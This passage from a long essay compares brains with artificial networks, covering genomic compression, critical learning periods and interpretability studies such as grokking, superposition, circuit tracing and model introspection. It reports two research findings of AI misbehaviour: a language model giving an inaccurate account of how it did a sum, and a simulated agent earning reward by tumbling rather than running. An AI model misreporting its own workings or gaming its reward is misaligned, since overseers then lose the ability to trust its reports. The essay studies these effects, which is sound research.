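Other assumptions shrink the gap but don't close it. If each neuron could connect only to 10,000 cells nearby, identifying each target would take about 13 bits, and the list would still be about 200,000 times too long. *Lost in translation* allows just one bit per synapse, which makes the list about 17,000 times too long. In a small animal there is no gap. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, calculate that the genome of *C. elegans* can hold about 2 × 10^8 bits, while a table showing which of its 302 neurons connect needs only about 9 × 10^4.

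A mammal's genome must therefore contain rules for growing a brain, and a short rule can wire any number of cells. For example, the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" produces a grid of any size. A rule can also depend on the molecules on a cell's surface, so that axons carrying one marker connect only to cells carrying another. *Lost in translation* concludes that much of the brain's functional architecture must differ from person to person, since the genome is the main thing people's brains share and it can't specify that much. If so, there is no single human wiring diagram to copy, even in principle.

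The calculation gives some support to people who want to copy only the brain's design rules, because it sets an upper limit on how long those rules can be. But that limit, 775 megabytes, is nearly 40,000 times the size of the code for a large language model's architecture, which might take up 20 kilobytes. The brain's rules are probably far shorter than the limit, since much of the genome has no known function and the rest is used to build the whole body, but nobody knows how much shorter.

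Short rules can also be very hard to interpret. The genome contains genes for proteins and sequences that control when cells make them, but no section that describes the cortex. The shape of the cortex results from billions of cells responding to one another. Predicting that shape from the DNA would mean simulating much of the chemistry of growth, which could be harder than simulating the finished brain.

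The genome also can't build anything without a cell to read it. A mother fruit fly leaves molecules made from a gene called *bicoid* at one end of her egg, and the protein made from them spreads out and marks where the head should go. If she lacks working copies of the gene, her embryos develop without heads, even if they inherit a working copy from their father. So a complete growth plan includes the contents of the egg and the physics that folds proteins and spreads chemicals, none of which is counted in the 6.2 billion bits.

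### Animals that start out skilled

Zador uses the bottleneck in a broader argument that animals owe most of their abilities to evolution rather than to learning during their lives, and that the genome carries these abilities as wiring rules. Spiders are ready to hunt when they hatch, and a colt can walk within hours. Two closely related species of deer mouse dig very different burrows, and pups raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig like their biological parents. Zador argues that no learning algorithm could produce these abilities from so little experience.

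He also explains why natural selection would favour this. Suppose one species has 98% of its adult ability at birth, and another starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up. If they are otherwise equal, more of the first species survive the month, so it outcompetes the second. Learning is an advantage when the world changes faster than genes can. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local ones are.

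This seems to contradict Byrnes's view that most of the human brain learns from scratch, but the examples don't settle the matter, because spiders have no cortex and Byrnes credits a newborn mammal's skills to the brainstem. Zador calls humans an outlier, since we spend longer learning than perhaps any other animal. His best evidence about regions that Byrnes calls learned comes from the hippocampus. Rat pups have place cells the first time they explore outside the nest, although the cells' fields depend on where each pup goes. Byrnes could answer that the genome supplies a learning algorithm that forms such cells very quickly. They would then disagree mostly about how much structure that algorithm starts with, which is what matters to someone building a machine.

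Zador concluded that an AI could match human abilities only if it were built much like a brain. That conclusion has held up less well, because language models now match many of those abilities without a brain's wiring.

### A small network that writes a larger one

Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tested whether a short set of rules could produce a network that works before it has any experience. They gave each neuron in an ordinary network a tag of ones and zeros, somewhat like the markers on a real cell's surface. A second, much smaller network, which they called the genomic network, took the tags of two neurons and calculated the strength of the connection between them. By running it on every pair, they could generate all the large network's weights.

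The researchers trained the two networks in turns. For handwritten digits, the large network learned from 10,000 images, and the genomic network then learned to reproduce the resulting weights as closely as it could. The large network started the next round from these reproduced weights. After 500 rounds, the researchers tested a newly generated network with no further training. Guessing would score 10% on either task in the table.

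| Task | Numbers in the full network | Compression | Score before further training | Score when fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small colour photographs | about 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

The smallest of these genomes had 613 numbers. A network compressed about 3,500-fold still played the video game BeamRider almost perfectly from the start.

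These ratios are far below 600,000, but the brain doesn't have to match that figure, because chance and experience can determine much of its wiring. Part of the compression was easy to achieve, because engineers can often delete 90% of an ordinary network's weights with little loss. The researchers also chose the number of layers and units themselves. Their result shows that a compact rule can encode a skill, but the rule calculates each connection in one step and involves no growth.

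The compressed networks started ahead but didn't learn any faster from there. Starting from a digit network slightly slowed learning on pictures of clothes. Transfer from photographs to house numbers worked better. A network generated from its genome reached 50% accuracy in 3.2 passes through the data when only the first layer was carried over, compared with 4.8 for one that received the original weights. The small genome seems to have kept general visual features and dropped some that suited only the photographs.

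A simulated cheetah gave a similar result. Without compression, it often learned to move by tumbling or sliding on its back, which earned as much reward as running. Networks produced from a genome compressed only 4.9-fold ran normally, and they adapted much faster than uncompressed networks when the researchers made gravity 50% stronger. Zador had suggested in 2019 that the genome's small size might be an advantage for this reason. He noted that evolution could have made our genome bigger, since one lungfish species has a genome over 40 times larger. The lungfish comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the extra DNA is repeated sequences, which add little information.

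### Critical periods

Brain development also depends on the timing of experience. During a critical period, experience shapes a circuit far more than it can later. Hubel and Wiesel found the best-known example when they sewed one eye shut in newborn kittens for several months. After they reopened it, the kittens saw very poorly through that eye, and most cells in the visual cortex responded only to the other one. The same procedure had much less effect on adult cats. In people, uncorrected eye defects in early childhood leave about one adult in fifty with amblyopia, a lasting weakness of vision.

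Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, think textbooks exaggerate what happened in the kittens. Most of those cells normally receive signals from both eyes, so the open eye's existing connections could grow stronger without it having to take over cells it had no connection to. They also cite later work in which kittens recovered much of their sight after seeing with both eyes together, so the damage is less permanent than the name suggests.

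Biologists usually explain critical periods by chemistry, saying that the window closes as inhibitory circuits and other brakes on plasticity mature. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, found a similar effect in artificial networks, which have no such brakes. They trained a network to classify small photographs, which they blurred at first to imitate a cataract. They then trained it on sharp pictures for another 160 epochs (passes through the data), enough for an unimpaired network to learn the task fully. If the blur had lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never matched an unimpaired one, and in the worst cases it made three times as many errors. A 40-epoch spell of blur did the most harm when it began around epoch 30 and almost none when it began late.

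Turning the pictures upside down early in training did no lasting harm. Replacing them with random noise did less harm than blurring them, because a network learns nothing from noise but learns from blurred pictures that the world has no fine detail. Similarly, rearing animals in the dark can lengthen the critical period and leave milder effects.

Achille and colleagues used Fisher information to see what had changed inside the network. A weight's Fisher information, F, measures how heavily the network's output depends on that weight. A small change δ in the weight alters the output by an amount proportional to F × δ². In normal training, the total across all weights rose quickly and then fell, even as accuracy kept improving, and the network was most sensitive to blur while the total was high. Blur early in training made the network rely mainly on its top layer. The network shifted back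 to its middle layers only if the blur ended soon enough.

However, the network can recover. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, repeated the experiment and looked at the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights. The rate normally starts at 0.1 and shrinks by 3% every epoch. After 100 epochs of blurred pictures it is 0.1 × 0.97^100, or about 0.005, so training on sharp pictures begins with a rate only a twentieth of the original. When Pawlak set the rate back to 0.1 at that point, nearly all the lasting damage disappeared, so an engineer can reopen the critical period by changing one number. A falling learning rate can't be the only cause of critical periods, though, because Achille and colleagues also saw them with a constant rate.

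The reset worked less well when Pawlak had blurred only some categories. The network kept confusing those categories with the others, even though its overall accuracy was high.

Later work suggests that the effect comes from how layered networks learn, rather than from one particular design. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) reports it in networks with no nonlinearity, and *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that networks controlling simulated walkers lose plasticity fastest very early in training. *One Period to Rule Them All* (2025) gives a way to detect when the critical period ends, so that engineers can stop using training methods that only help early on.

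Human critical periods may need a biological cause. *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (2024) describes two explanations for why adults struggle with new languages. Either the brain matures, or learning a first language itself fixes the connections. Delaying a language model's exposure to a second language made little difference to how well it learned that language. The model behaved more like a person only when the researchers deliberately made its weights harder to change partway through training. Someone copying a human brain would therefore need to copy how its plasticity changes with age as well as its learning rules, while someone building a useful machine would probably prefer to leave those changes out.

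### Sight in the auditory cortex

If growth rules are general, a patch of cortex might develop to suit whatever signals reach it. Mriganka Sur's group at MIT tested this in ferrets. The day after birth, surgeons cut off the normal input to the auditory thalamus, which relays signals about sound to the auditory cortex, and destroyed one of the eye's usual targets. Axons from the eye then grew into the auditory thalamus, so the auditory cortex developed with visual input.

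In *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (2000), Sharma, Angelucci and Sur examined the animals as adults. Many cells in a normal visual cortex respond best to lines at a particular angle, and cells that prefer similar angles sit together. The rewired auditory cortex also had such cells, and they were as selective as those in the visual cortex, but their arrangement was less orderly. It had 1.1 pinwheels (points around which all the preferred angles meet) per square millimetre, compared with 4.5 in the visual cortex. The long sideways connections had also changed. A dye injected at one spot labelled about 12 patches of connected cells in both the visual and the rewired cortex, but 4 in a normal auditory cortex.

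The animals could also use this input. According to MIT News, ferrets trained to respond differently to light and sound treated signals arriving through the rewired path as light. Makin and Krakauer report that this ability disappeared when the experimenters destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, which is strong evidence that the animals relied on that cortex. The rewired path also let ferrets tell coarse stripes from fine ones, though less sharply than the normal visual path does.

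Byrnes's claim that the cortex runs roughly one learning algorithm fits these results well. Makin and Krakauer interpret them more narrowly. Auditory and visual cortex already share a basic circuit, in which signals from the thalamus arrive in a middle layer and local connections amplify them. The behavioural tests also didn't show that the ferrets could use the cells' preference for particular angles. Nobody knows whether the same thing would happen if visual signals went to the prefrontal cortex, which has a different structure. The experiment therefore supports a common design for the primary sensory areas, but provides little evidence about the areas involved in planning or language.

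Sharma and colleagues note that most of the rewired input came from a different class of retinal cell than the one that normally supplies visual cortex. The input could therefore account for some of the map's untidiness, which might otherwise suggest that auditory cortex is specialised from the start. A builder can reasonably conclude from the ferrets that one growth plan can serve more than one sense, provided they also provide suitable connections to the rest of the brain.

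### Designs that evolution couldn't reach

Evolutionary history also limits the growth plan. Learning can change a synapse directly, but evolution can change one only by altering the genome, and each altered genome has to produce an animal that survives and breeds. Suppose a brain design scores 5 for survival and a better one scores 9, but every route between them passes through a design that scores 2. Natural selection will usually keep the design that scores 5. An engineer can take a machine apart and rebuild it as the design that scores 9, even if it doesn't work for a year in between.

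The vertebrate eye shows what this can lead to. The retina grows out of the embryonic brain, and the way it folds leaves the light-sensitive cells at the back, behind the nerve fibres that carry their signals. The fibres leave the eye through a hole in the retina, which creates a blind spot. The octopus eye evolved separately, with the fibres behind the light-sensitive cells, and has no blind spot. To reverse the vertebrate retina, evolution would have to change an early step in development that many later steps depend on, while keeping all the intermediate animals able to see.

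Many genes also have several jobs, which makes early steps even harder to change. People with one faulty copy of *PAX6* are often born with little or no iris. Babies with two faulty copies have no eyes and severe brain defects, and rarely survive. Evolution can get round such limits, but only slowly and with luck. An accidental second copy of a gene can take on a new job while the first keeps doing the old one, and small populations sometimes drift through slightly harmful stages.

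Zador notes that the basic organisation of the neocortex was in place about 100 million years ago, and that the human brain seems to use no fundamentally new principles. A feature this old may have lasted because it is the best solution available, or because so much else depends on it that no animal could survive losing it. Comparing species can't easily separate these explanations if all of them inherited the same growth programme. This makes evolution an uncertain guide to what a machine needs, but an engineer can test the explanations by building one machine with the feature and another without it.

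### Growing artificial networks

A few researchers have tried to grow networks from developmental rules. In *Neural networks grown and self-organized by noise* (2019), a network grows from a single computational "cell" and then wires itself with a rule modelled on the developing visual system. This process produces pooling, in which each unit gathers signals from a small neighbourhood. Designers of convolutional networks normally specify pooling by hand.

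In *Towards Self-Assembling Artificial Neural Networks through Neural Developmental Programs*, Najarro, Sudhakaran and Risi (2023) use one neural network to control the growth of another. Each unit in the growing network exchanges information only with its neighbours, much as cells in an embryo do, and the controlling network uses that information to determine where to add units and how to connect them. The researchers trained the controlling network in several ways, including artificial evolution and supervised learning, and describe the work as initial steps.

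*Complex computation from developmental priors* keeps the number of units fixed and changes only their wiring rules. Each neuron has a list of gene activities, and a table O gives the effect of each pair of genes on a connection. If the sending neuron's list is x and the receiving neuron's is y, the weight between them is

w = Σ x_a O_ab y_b

added up over every pair of genes a and b. If x is (1, 0), y is (0, 1) and the table gives 0.5 for the first gene paired with the second, the weight is 0.5. Connecting 1,000 neurons to another 1,000 normally takes a million weights. With ten genes per neuron, the lists and the table contain 20,100 numbers, about 50 times fewer.

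Having fewer numbers to adjust doesn't make the network easier to train. Backpropagation can correct each weight of an ordinary network separately, but changing one entry in the table alters thousands of weights at once, and a change that improves some may make others worse. Rules that add or remove units are even harder to train, because growth involves yes-or-no decisions that backpropagation can't adjust smoothly. So far, the grown networks have handled small problems, and the leading AI models all use architectures specified by people and weights set directly by training.

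Engineers also don't face the main constraint that requires brains to be grown. An animal can't pass its synapses on to its young, so whatever its species has learned through evolution must be encoded in its genome. A company, by contrast, can copy every weight of a trained model, and with them everything the model has learned. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights takes up two terabytes, which a connection carrying a gigabyte a second can transfer in about half an hour.

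A bottleneck might still be worth adding if it makes networks generalise better, as it seemed to in the cheetah and house-number experiments. But Shuvaev and colleagues didn't try to compete with the best systems of the time, and their largest gains came from networks that had overfitted simple tasks. It is an open question whether a small genome would help a network that has already learned from trillions of words, and testing this would cost far more than any experiment in this line of research so far.

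## Whether trained models are as hard to read as brains

A company that copies every weight of a model gets a perfect working copy, but its engineers may still not know how the model works. Neuroscientists have the same problem with brains, and they also can't yet collect all the data. Better microscopes and probes would help them collect it but might not help them interpret it. One way to find out how hard interpretation is would be to study a machine whose parts and activity can all be recorded.

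### A chip with a perfect wiring diagram

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor that ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, Atari's games console. Enthusiasts had already photographed the chip's silicon and mapped the connections between its 3,510 transistors accurately enough to run the original games in simulation. Jonas and Kording simulated the chip as it started Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, recorded the state of every transistor, and counted each switch from off to on as a spike.

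Engineers understand this chip completely. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and uses the result to move numbers between small stores called registers or do arithmetic on them. If the methods worked, they should have led towards that description. The table shows what they produced instead.

| What the researchers did | What they found | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted transistors by their connections | Several apparent types | There is only one physical type |
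| Compared each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors strongly "tuned" to brightness | The tuned examples had no direct role in setting brightness |
| Looked for transistors that switched together | Weak links between pairs but strong patterns across the group, as in brains | The interactions between transistors are very simple |
| Averaged activity over patches of the chip | Rhythms that varied by region, much like brain waves | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
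| Tested whether one region's past activity helped predict another's | Some real influences, but in Pitfall none from the accumulator (a store for results) to the registers | The accumulator does affect the registers |
| Reduced all the activity to six patterns | Patterns that matched the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | Both signals are real, but they explain little about how the chip processes information |

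Jonas and Kording also tried the equivalent of brain lesions. They jammed each transistor on and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game. Jamming any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and jamming any one of 200 others stopped two. Another 186 were each necessary for only one game, so a researcher who knew nothing about computers might have wrongly concluded that some transistors were specific to Donkey Kong.

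No transistor on the chip is specific to Donkey Kong. Suppose one transistor helps an adding circuit carry a 1 to the next column, and damaging it stops all carrying. In binary, 2 + 5 is 010 + 101, which needs no carrying, so the damaged chip still gets 7. But 3 + 5 is 011 + 101, and without carrying the chip gets 110, or 6. If only one game happens to add 3 and 5 while starting up, only that game crashes. The damage does cause the crash, but naming the transistor after that game would reflect which games the researchers chose rather than what the transistor does.

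Several neuroscientists thought the test was unfair. Michael Lewicki of Case Western Reserve University told Communications of the ACM that one group's failure with a chip doesn't mean a whole field, working for decades with specialised tools, will fail with the brain. He agreed that data alone aren't enough, and compared neuroscience to astronomy before Newton, when people had recorded the planets' movements but couldn't explain them. Jonas and Kording would mostly agree. They say that better theories would have helped most, since anyone who knew that processors contain adders could have looked for one.

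Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, points out that the study left out one of the best methods, stimulating small groups of cells to see what responds. An experimenter who changed the voltage on one transistor would soon learn how it worked. They could then move on to groups of a few transistors, then to adders and registers, and might eventually arrive at the engineers' description. This is a good reply, because the study intervened only by breaking things. But it assumes that the experimenter can tell where one module ends and the next begins, and Benster admits that nobody knows whether brains have such modules. Stimulating the worm's neurons one at a time produced a useful atlas of responses, but it hasn't yet produced a working model of the worm.

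Researchers now have a wiring map of the fruit fly's brain but no full explanation of what its parts do, which is close to their position with the chip. Yin and Cardona (2026), in *Neural circuit function inference with LLMs*, wrote software that searched the literature for experiments on the roughly 9,000 types of neuron in the fly's brain. The papers it downloaded covered only 411 of them. Yin and Cardona then gave a language model the wiring around each type, along with the known functions of other types, and asked it to guess what the neuron did. For 488 types whose known functions were withheld, the guesses resembled the published descriptions more than they resembled descriptions of other types. Replacing the neurons' names with dummy names made only a modest difference, so the model wasn't just remembering papers. Removing the known functions of other types as well made the guesses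 much worse, so even with a map, the software depended heavily on earlier experiments. The test scored each guess by how similar its text was to the published description, so a guess could score well while getting an important detail wrong.

### Networks that nobody designed in detail

A trained network is in some ways a better test of neuroscientists' methods than a chip. Nobody planned its weights, so there is no blueprint that could make a wrong method look right. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) proposes using such networks for this purpose. A researcher would analyse a network, form a hypothesis about how it works, and then test it by changing the network. The network has no unrecorded regions or unmeasured chemicals, so the researcher can't blame them if the prediction fails.

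Studies of artificial networks have cast doubt on neuroscientists' long-standing practice of paying special attention to neurons that respond strongly to one kind of stimulus. Lindsay cites several in which this selectivity mattered much less to performance than neuroscientists would have expected, and sometimes more selectivity went with worse performance.

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, doubt that anyone will find a short explanation of a network trained on a complicated task. A player who follows three rules will never lose at tic-tac-toe, although there are 255,168 possible games, but nobody has found similar rules for Go. A network that recognises photographs has to store many facts about what things look like, most of which don't follow from any general principle. Attempts to shrink such networks had mostly stalled at about 100,000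 adjustable numbers, still far too many for a person to follow. By contrast, the code for such a network can fit in fewer than 100 lines. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that neuroscientists, too, should study how brains develop and learn before trying to explain what the resulting brain does.

This is a strong argument against hoping for a complete explanation that fits in someone's head, but a weaker one against partial explanations. A doctor can know which part of the brain stores a patient's memories without knowing everything in them. Similarly, a network could store a million facts but use a fairly simple method to look them up. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to find the algorithms inside trained networks, are mostly looking for such methods.

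### How a small network learned to add

The most complete success so far in reading a trained model is on a very small problem. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2, because 14 − 12 = 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to do the same kind of addition on a clock with 113 hours.

The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It first memorised these and got the rest wrong. Much later in training, it began to answer the unseen sums correctly too, a change researchers call grokking. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), someone discovered it after going on holiday and forgetting to stop a training run.

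To find out what the network had learned, Nanda and colleagues looked for patterns in its weights and activations. They found that it turned each number into a position on a circle, stored as a cosine and a sine. It then combined the two positions using formulas that many people learn at school:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

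The network scores each possible answer c as cos(w(a + b − c)), where a and b are the numbers to add and w is the angle the network turns through for each step of 1. The score is highest when c is correct.

The 12-hour clock makes this easy to check, because each hour is 30 degrees. The number 9 is at 270 degrees, with a cosine of 0 and a sine of −1. The number 5 is at 150 degrees, with a cosine of −0.87 and a sine of 0.5. The formulas give

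cosine: (0 × −0.87) − (−1 × 0.5) = 0.5

sine: (−1 × −0.87) + (0 × 0.5) = 0.87

which is the position at 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The answer 2 gets a score of 1, while 3 gets 0.87 and 8, on the opposite side of the clock, gets −1.

With 113 numbers on one circle, neighbours are only about 3 degrees apart, so an answer that is wrong by one still scores 0.998. The network avoids this problem by using several circles with bigger steps. The main example used five, on which adding 1 meant moving 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 places round a circle of 113. The right answer scores 1 on every circle, for a total of 5. If all five count equally, an answer that is too high by one scores 0.71 − 0.37 − 0.65 − 0.69 − 0.97, or about −1.97, so the two are easy to tell apart.

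Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the five frequencies, after which the network could no longer add. It could still add when they removed everything else. They also used the explanation to follow the network through training. The circles started to form while the network was still getting unseen sums wrong, and its accuracy on those sums improved suddenly when training removed the memorised answers. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) attributes the switch to the training rule, which penalises large weights. The general method can give equally confident answers with smaller weights than memorising needs.

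This network has more than 200,000 weights, far more than the chip has transistors, yet researchers worked out how it adds. Their task was easier because the network does only one thing. Jonas and Kording had said that their lesions would have been more useful if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. The formulas had also been known to mathematicians for centuries, so the researchers recognised them when they appeared.

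Researchers might easily have missed these patterns. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes networks that learned multiplication instead of addition. Their weights seemed to contain every frequency at once because researchers were analysing them with a mathematical tool suited to addition. Some researchers concluded that the networks were using a much less readable algorithm. Multiplying numbers is the same as adding their logarithms, and clock arithmetic has its own version of logarithms. On a 7-hour clock, for example, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. The number 2 is the second power and 4 is the fourth, so their product is the sixth power, which is 1. (The ordinary product is 8, which is also 1 on that clock.) When researchers arranged the numbers in order of their powers, a few clear frequencies appeared.

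*Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) notes that in 2023 Zhong and colleagues found that networks also learn to add with a second common algorithm, which they named Pizza, and with mixtures of Pizza and the clock. The Pizza method starts with the point midway between the two numbers on the circle. The midpoint of 3 and 5 on a clock lies in the direction of 4, which is half their sum. But 12 and 6 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the clock and has no direction. A Pizza network therefore gives less confident answers for some pairs, and uses other circles to compensate.

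Because the two methods produce similar patterns, a good fit to one doesn't rule out the other. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that the Clock formulas explain 81% of the variation in the outputs of an artificial Pizza example, and vice versa. Researchers can tell the two apart by checking whether the network's confidence depends on how far apart the two numbers are. They could easily mistake one method for another in brains too, where a model that explained 81% of the variation would be considered very successful.

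### More features than units

In large models, researchers often can't give a single unit a sensible label, because the same unit may respond to legal English, written descriptions of cats' faces, and the letter Q. One explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units by representing each feature as a pattern of activity across many units.

Two units can store three features. Suppose the features' patterns are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is present, the activity is (1, 0). The network scores each feature by multiplying the activity by that feature's pattern, unit by unit, and adding the results, which gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The usual nonlinearity sets the negative scores to zero, leaving 1, 0 and 0, which correctly shows that only the first feature is present.

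If the first two features are present together, the activity is (0.5, 0.87), and the scores become 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The two positive scores still identify the features that are present, but each is half as large as it should be. Superposition therefore works best when few features are active at once. A model with thousands of units in each layer can use a huge number of directions that barely interfere with one another. Its units are hard to interpret one at a time because a single unit can respond to many features, as the first unit here responds to all three.

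Researchers try to undo superposition by training a second network to represent the first one's activity with many more units, called features, only a few of which may be active at a time. In 2025 Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used such a network, with up to 30 million features, to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku reached its answers. They published the method as *Circuit Tracing* and the findings as *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. When they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active first and helped activate features for Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is much better evidence than a correlation, because they predicted what a change would do and then tested the prediction.

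The same work showed how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the size of the answer, another used the 6 and the 9 to find that its last digit was 5, and together they gave 95. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) reports that other general models also represent numbers on several circles, and that one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, uses the same adding mechanism for "six months after August" as for ordinary sums. So some of what researchers learned from tiny networks carries over to larger ones.

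Later in 2025, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic examined how the same Claude model determines when to start a new line in text of a fixed width. The model has to track how many characters it has written without being given a count. They found features that were each active over a particular range of counts, somewhat like place cells in the hippocampus. The model stored the count along a curved line through its activity space, and some of its attention heads (the parts that compare words) aligned this curve with another representing the line's width. The researchers could also disrupt the count by inserting certain characters, much as optical illusions disrupt human vision.

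Such work still explains only part of what a model does. Anthropic's researchers said in 2025 that their tracing method gave them a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The substitute network they analysed predicted the same next word as the real model only about half the time, and it didn't show why the model attended to some words rather than others. Following the trace for a prompt of a few dozen words could take several hours. The model was small by the standards of the time, and much more capable models have appeared since.

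Some critics think more effort can't save the approach. *The Giant Hippocampus* (Seol, 2026) argues that interpretability researchers are repeating the mistake of the chip study, and that if these methods fail on 3,510 transistors, they will also fail on the 175 billion weights of GPT-3. The modular-addition network is a good counterexample to the argument from size. Activation patching, in which researchers copy activity from one run of a model into another, is an intervention, like swapping Texas for California, though Seol counts it as a way of mapping correlations. His criticism is fairer when researchers only look for units or directions that correlate with a topic.

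In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues examined networks small enough for them to list all the candidate explanations. They often found several different circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour, and several algorithms that fitted the same circuit. A large model may have many such rival explanations, and nobody could list them all. This resembles the degeneracy that makes brain circuits hard to reconstruct, except that here the researchers already have every weight. Further interventions can rule out some explanations but may still leave more than one.

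The people who know the methods best have also lowered their expectations. In March 2025 a team at Google DeepMind that included Neel Nanda tested whether features like Anthropic's would help detect harmful requests. A much simpler method, which trains one weighted sum on the model's activity, worked better. By the end of the year the team had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to partial methods that solve particular problems. *Mechanistic Indicators* describes the field as "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that researchers have collected many interesting results but don't agree on a framework for them. Neuroscientists could say something similar about their own field, but researchers can often test a new idea about a language model within hours.

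### Copying a visual cortex by training

If a trained network is easier to study than a brain, researchers could train one to behave like part of a brain and study that instead. In 2014 Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues compared networks trained to recognise objects with neurons in the visual system of monkeys. The best network's top layer predicted about half of the explainable variation in neurons' responses in the inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the monkey's object-recognition pathway. The network came to resemble the brain by learning a similar task, without being trained on brain recordings, although the researchers did have to fit a weighted sum of its units to each neuron.

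How much this resemblance means is hard to know. In 2024 Colin Conwell and colleagues compared over 200 networks with scans of human visual cortex and found that designs as different as convolutional networks and transformers predicted the scans about equally well, though at most one of them can have the brain's architecture. Senden, Dalla Porta and colleagues (2026) argue in *Functional Whole-Brain Models* that, for task-trained networks in general, a good prediction may reflect a principle shared with the brain or just the way engineers built the model. They propose starting with measured wiring and realistic activity over time, then also training the model to do tasks. The connectome-constrained models of the fly's visual system are a smaller-scale example of this approach.

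Researchers can also train a model directly on a brain's activity. Eric Wang, Andreas Tolias and colleagues did this to build Stanford's "digital twin" of mouse visual cortex, published in 2025. They recorded from mice watching films, including action films, because mice notice movement. One part of the model uses the eye's direction to estimate what reaches the retina, and another accounts for the mouse's running and pupil size. A shared core, trained on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice, turns the video into visual features. A last part combines these features to predict each neuron's response.

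The core also worked for new mice, so the researchers only had to fit the other parts to each animal, which took much less data. Although the model had learned only from natural films, it could also predict responses to moving dots and other patterns, which is harder than predicting responses to more natural films. The team then built a twin of the mouse in which other researchers had mapped a cubic millimetre of cortex with electron microscopes. From the twin's description of how each neuron responded, they could predict something about the cell's anatomical type and connections, which were not in the model's training data.

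Lindsay acknowledges the obvious objection that all this replaces one unreadable system with another. A twin might also predict the right responses for the wrong reasons. In 2023 Jenelle Feather and colleagues made images that produced almost the same activity in a network as a photograph of, say, a dog. People often couldn't tell what the images were meant to show. The network was insensitive to differences that matter to people, which tests with ordinary photographs hadn't revealed.

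The best reply is that a model, unlike a brain, doesn't tire, move or die. A researcher can show it a million images overnight, remove any part of it and then restore that part. Researchers can't test every possible image on a mouse. In 2019, Edgar Walker and colleagues instead used an earlier model of mouse cortex to design the image that should excite each neuron most, then showed these images to the same mice the next day. The neurons responded more strongly to them than to control images.

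Zhuokun Ding and colleagues used the 2025 twin to test whether neurons connect because they respond to similar features or because they respond to the same part of the scene. The two usually go together in recordings, but the twin represents them separately. In the mapped cortex, feature similarity predicted which cells had synapses with each other, even after allowing for how close their branches came. Responding to the same part of the scene did not predict this. So a partly unreadable model can help people discover something they can understand.

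The twin can't replace the animal, though, because in both studies the researchers had to go back to a mouse, or a map of one, to check the model. The twin also covers only vision in a passive animal and doesn't model how synapses change. Anyone who wants to use the cortex's principles would still have to extract them from the network, with the same tools that explain how a language model handles about a quarter of prompts.

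### Whether a model can read itself

Unlike a mouse, a language model can help researchers by answering questions about how it works, though its answers may not be true. After Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 using its two pathways, Anthropic's researchers asked how it had done the sum. It described adding the 6 and 9 and carrying the 1, the method taught in schools. It had probably learned that explanation from text, and learned to add in some other way that it couldn't describe.

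Jack Lindsey's *Emergent introspective awareness in large language models* (October 2025) tested whether models ever accurately report what is going on inside them. Lindsey first recorded the activity that a concept produces in a model, for example by comparing its activity on text in capital letters with its activity on ordinary text. He then told the model that he might inject a thought, added the recorded pattern to its activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether it noticed one. In a successful trial with the capital-letters pattern, the model said that it did and named something like shouting or loudness.

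Claude Opus 4.1 performed best, succeeding in about 20% of trials when Lindsey injected the concept at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials with no injection, it never reported one. It also reported the injection before it had written anything about the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own text. To check whether the injections simply made the model more likely to say yes, Lindsey also asked it questions whose correct answer was no. The injections didn't change its answers.

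Detecting the injected pattern is more impressive than naming it. A pattern that represents shouting makes words about shouting more likely, so a model that has detected something unusual will probably name the right concept without any further introspection. Lindsey also had to choose the injection strength carefully, because the model failed to detect injections that were too weak, and its answers strayed from the question when they were too strong.

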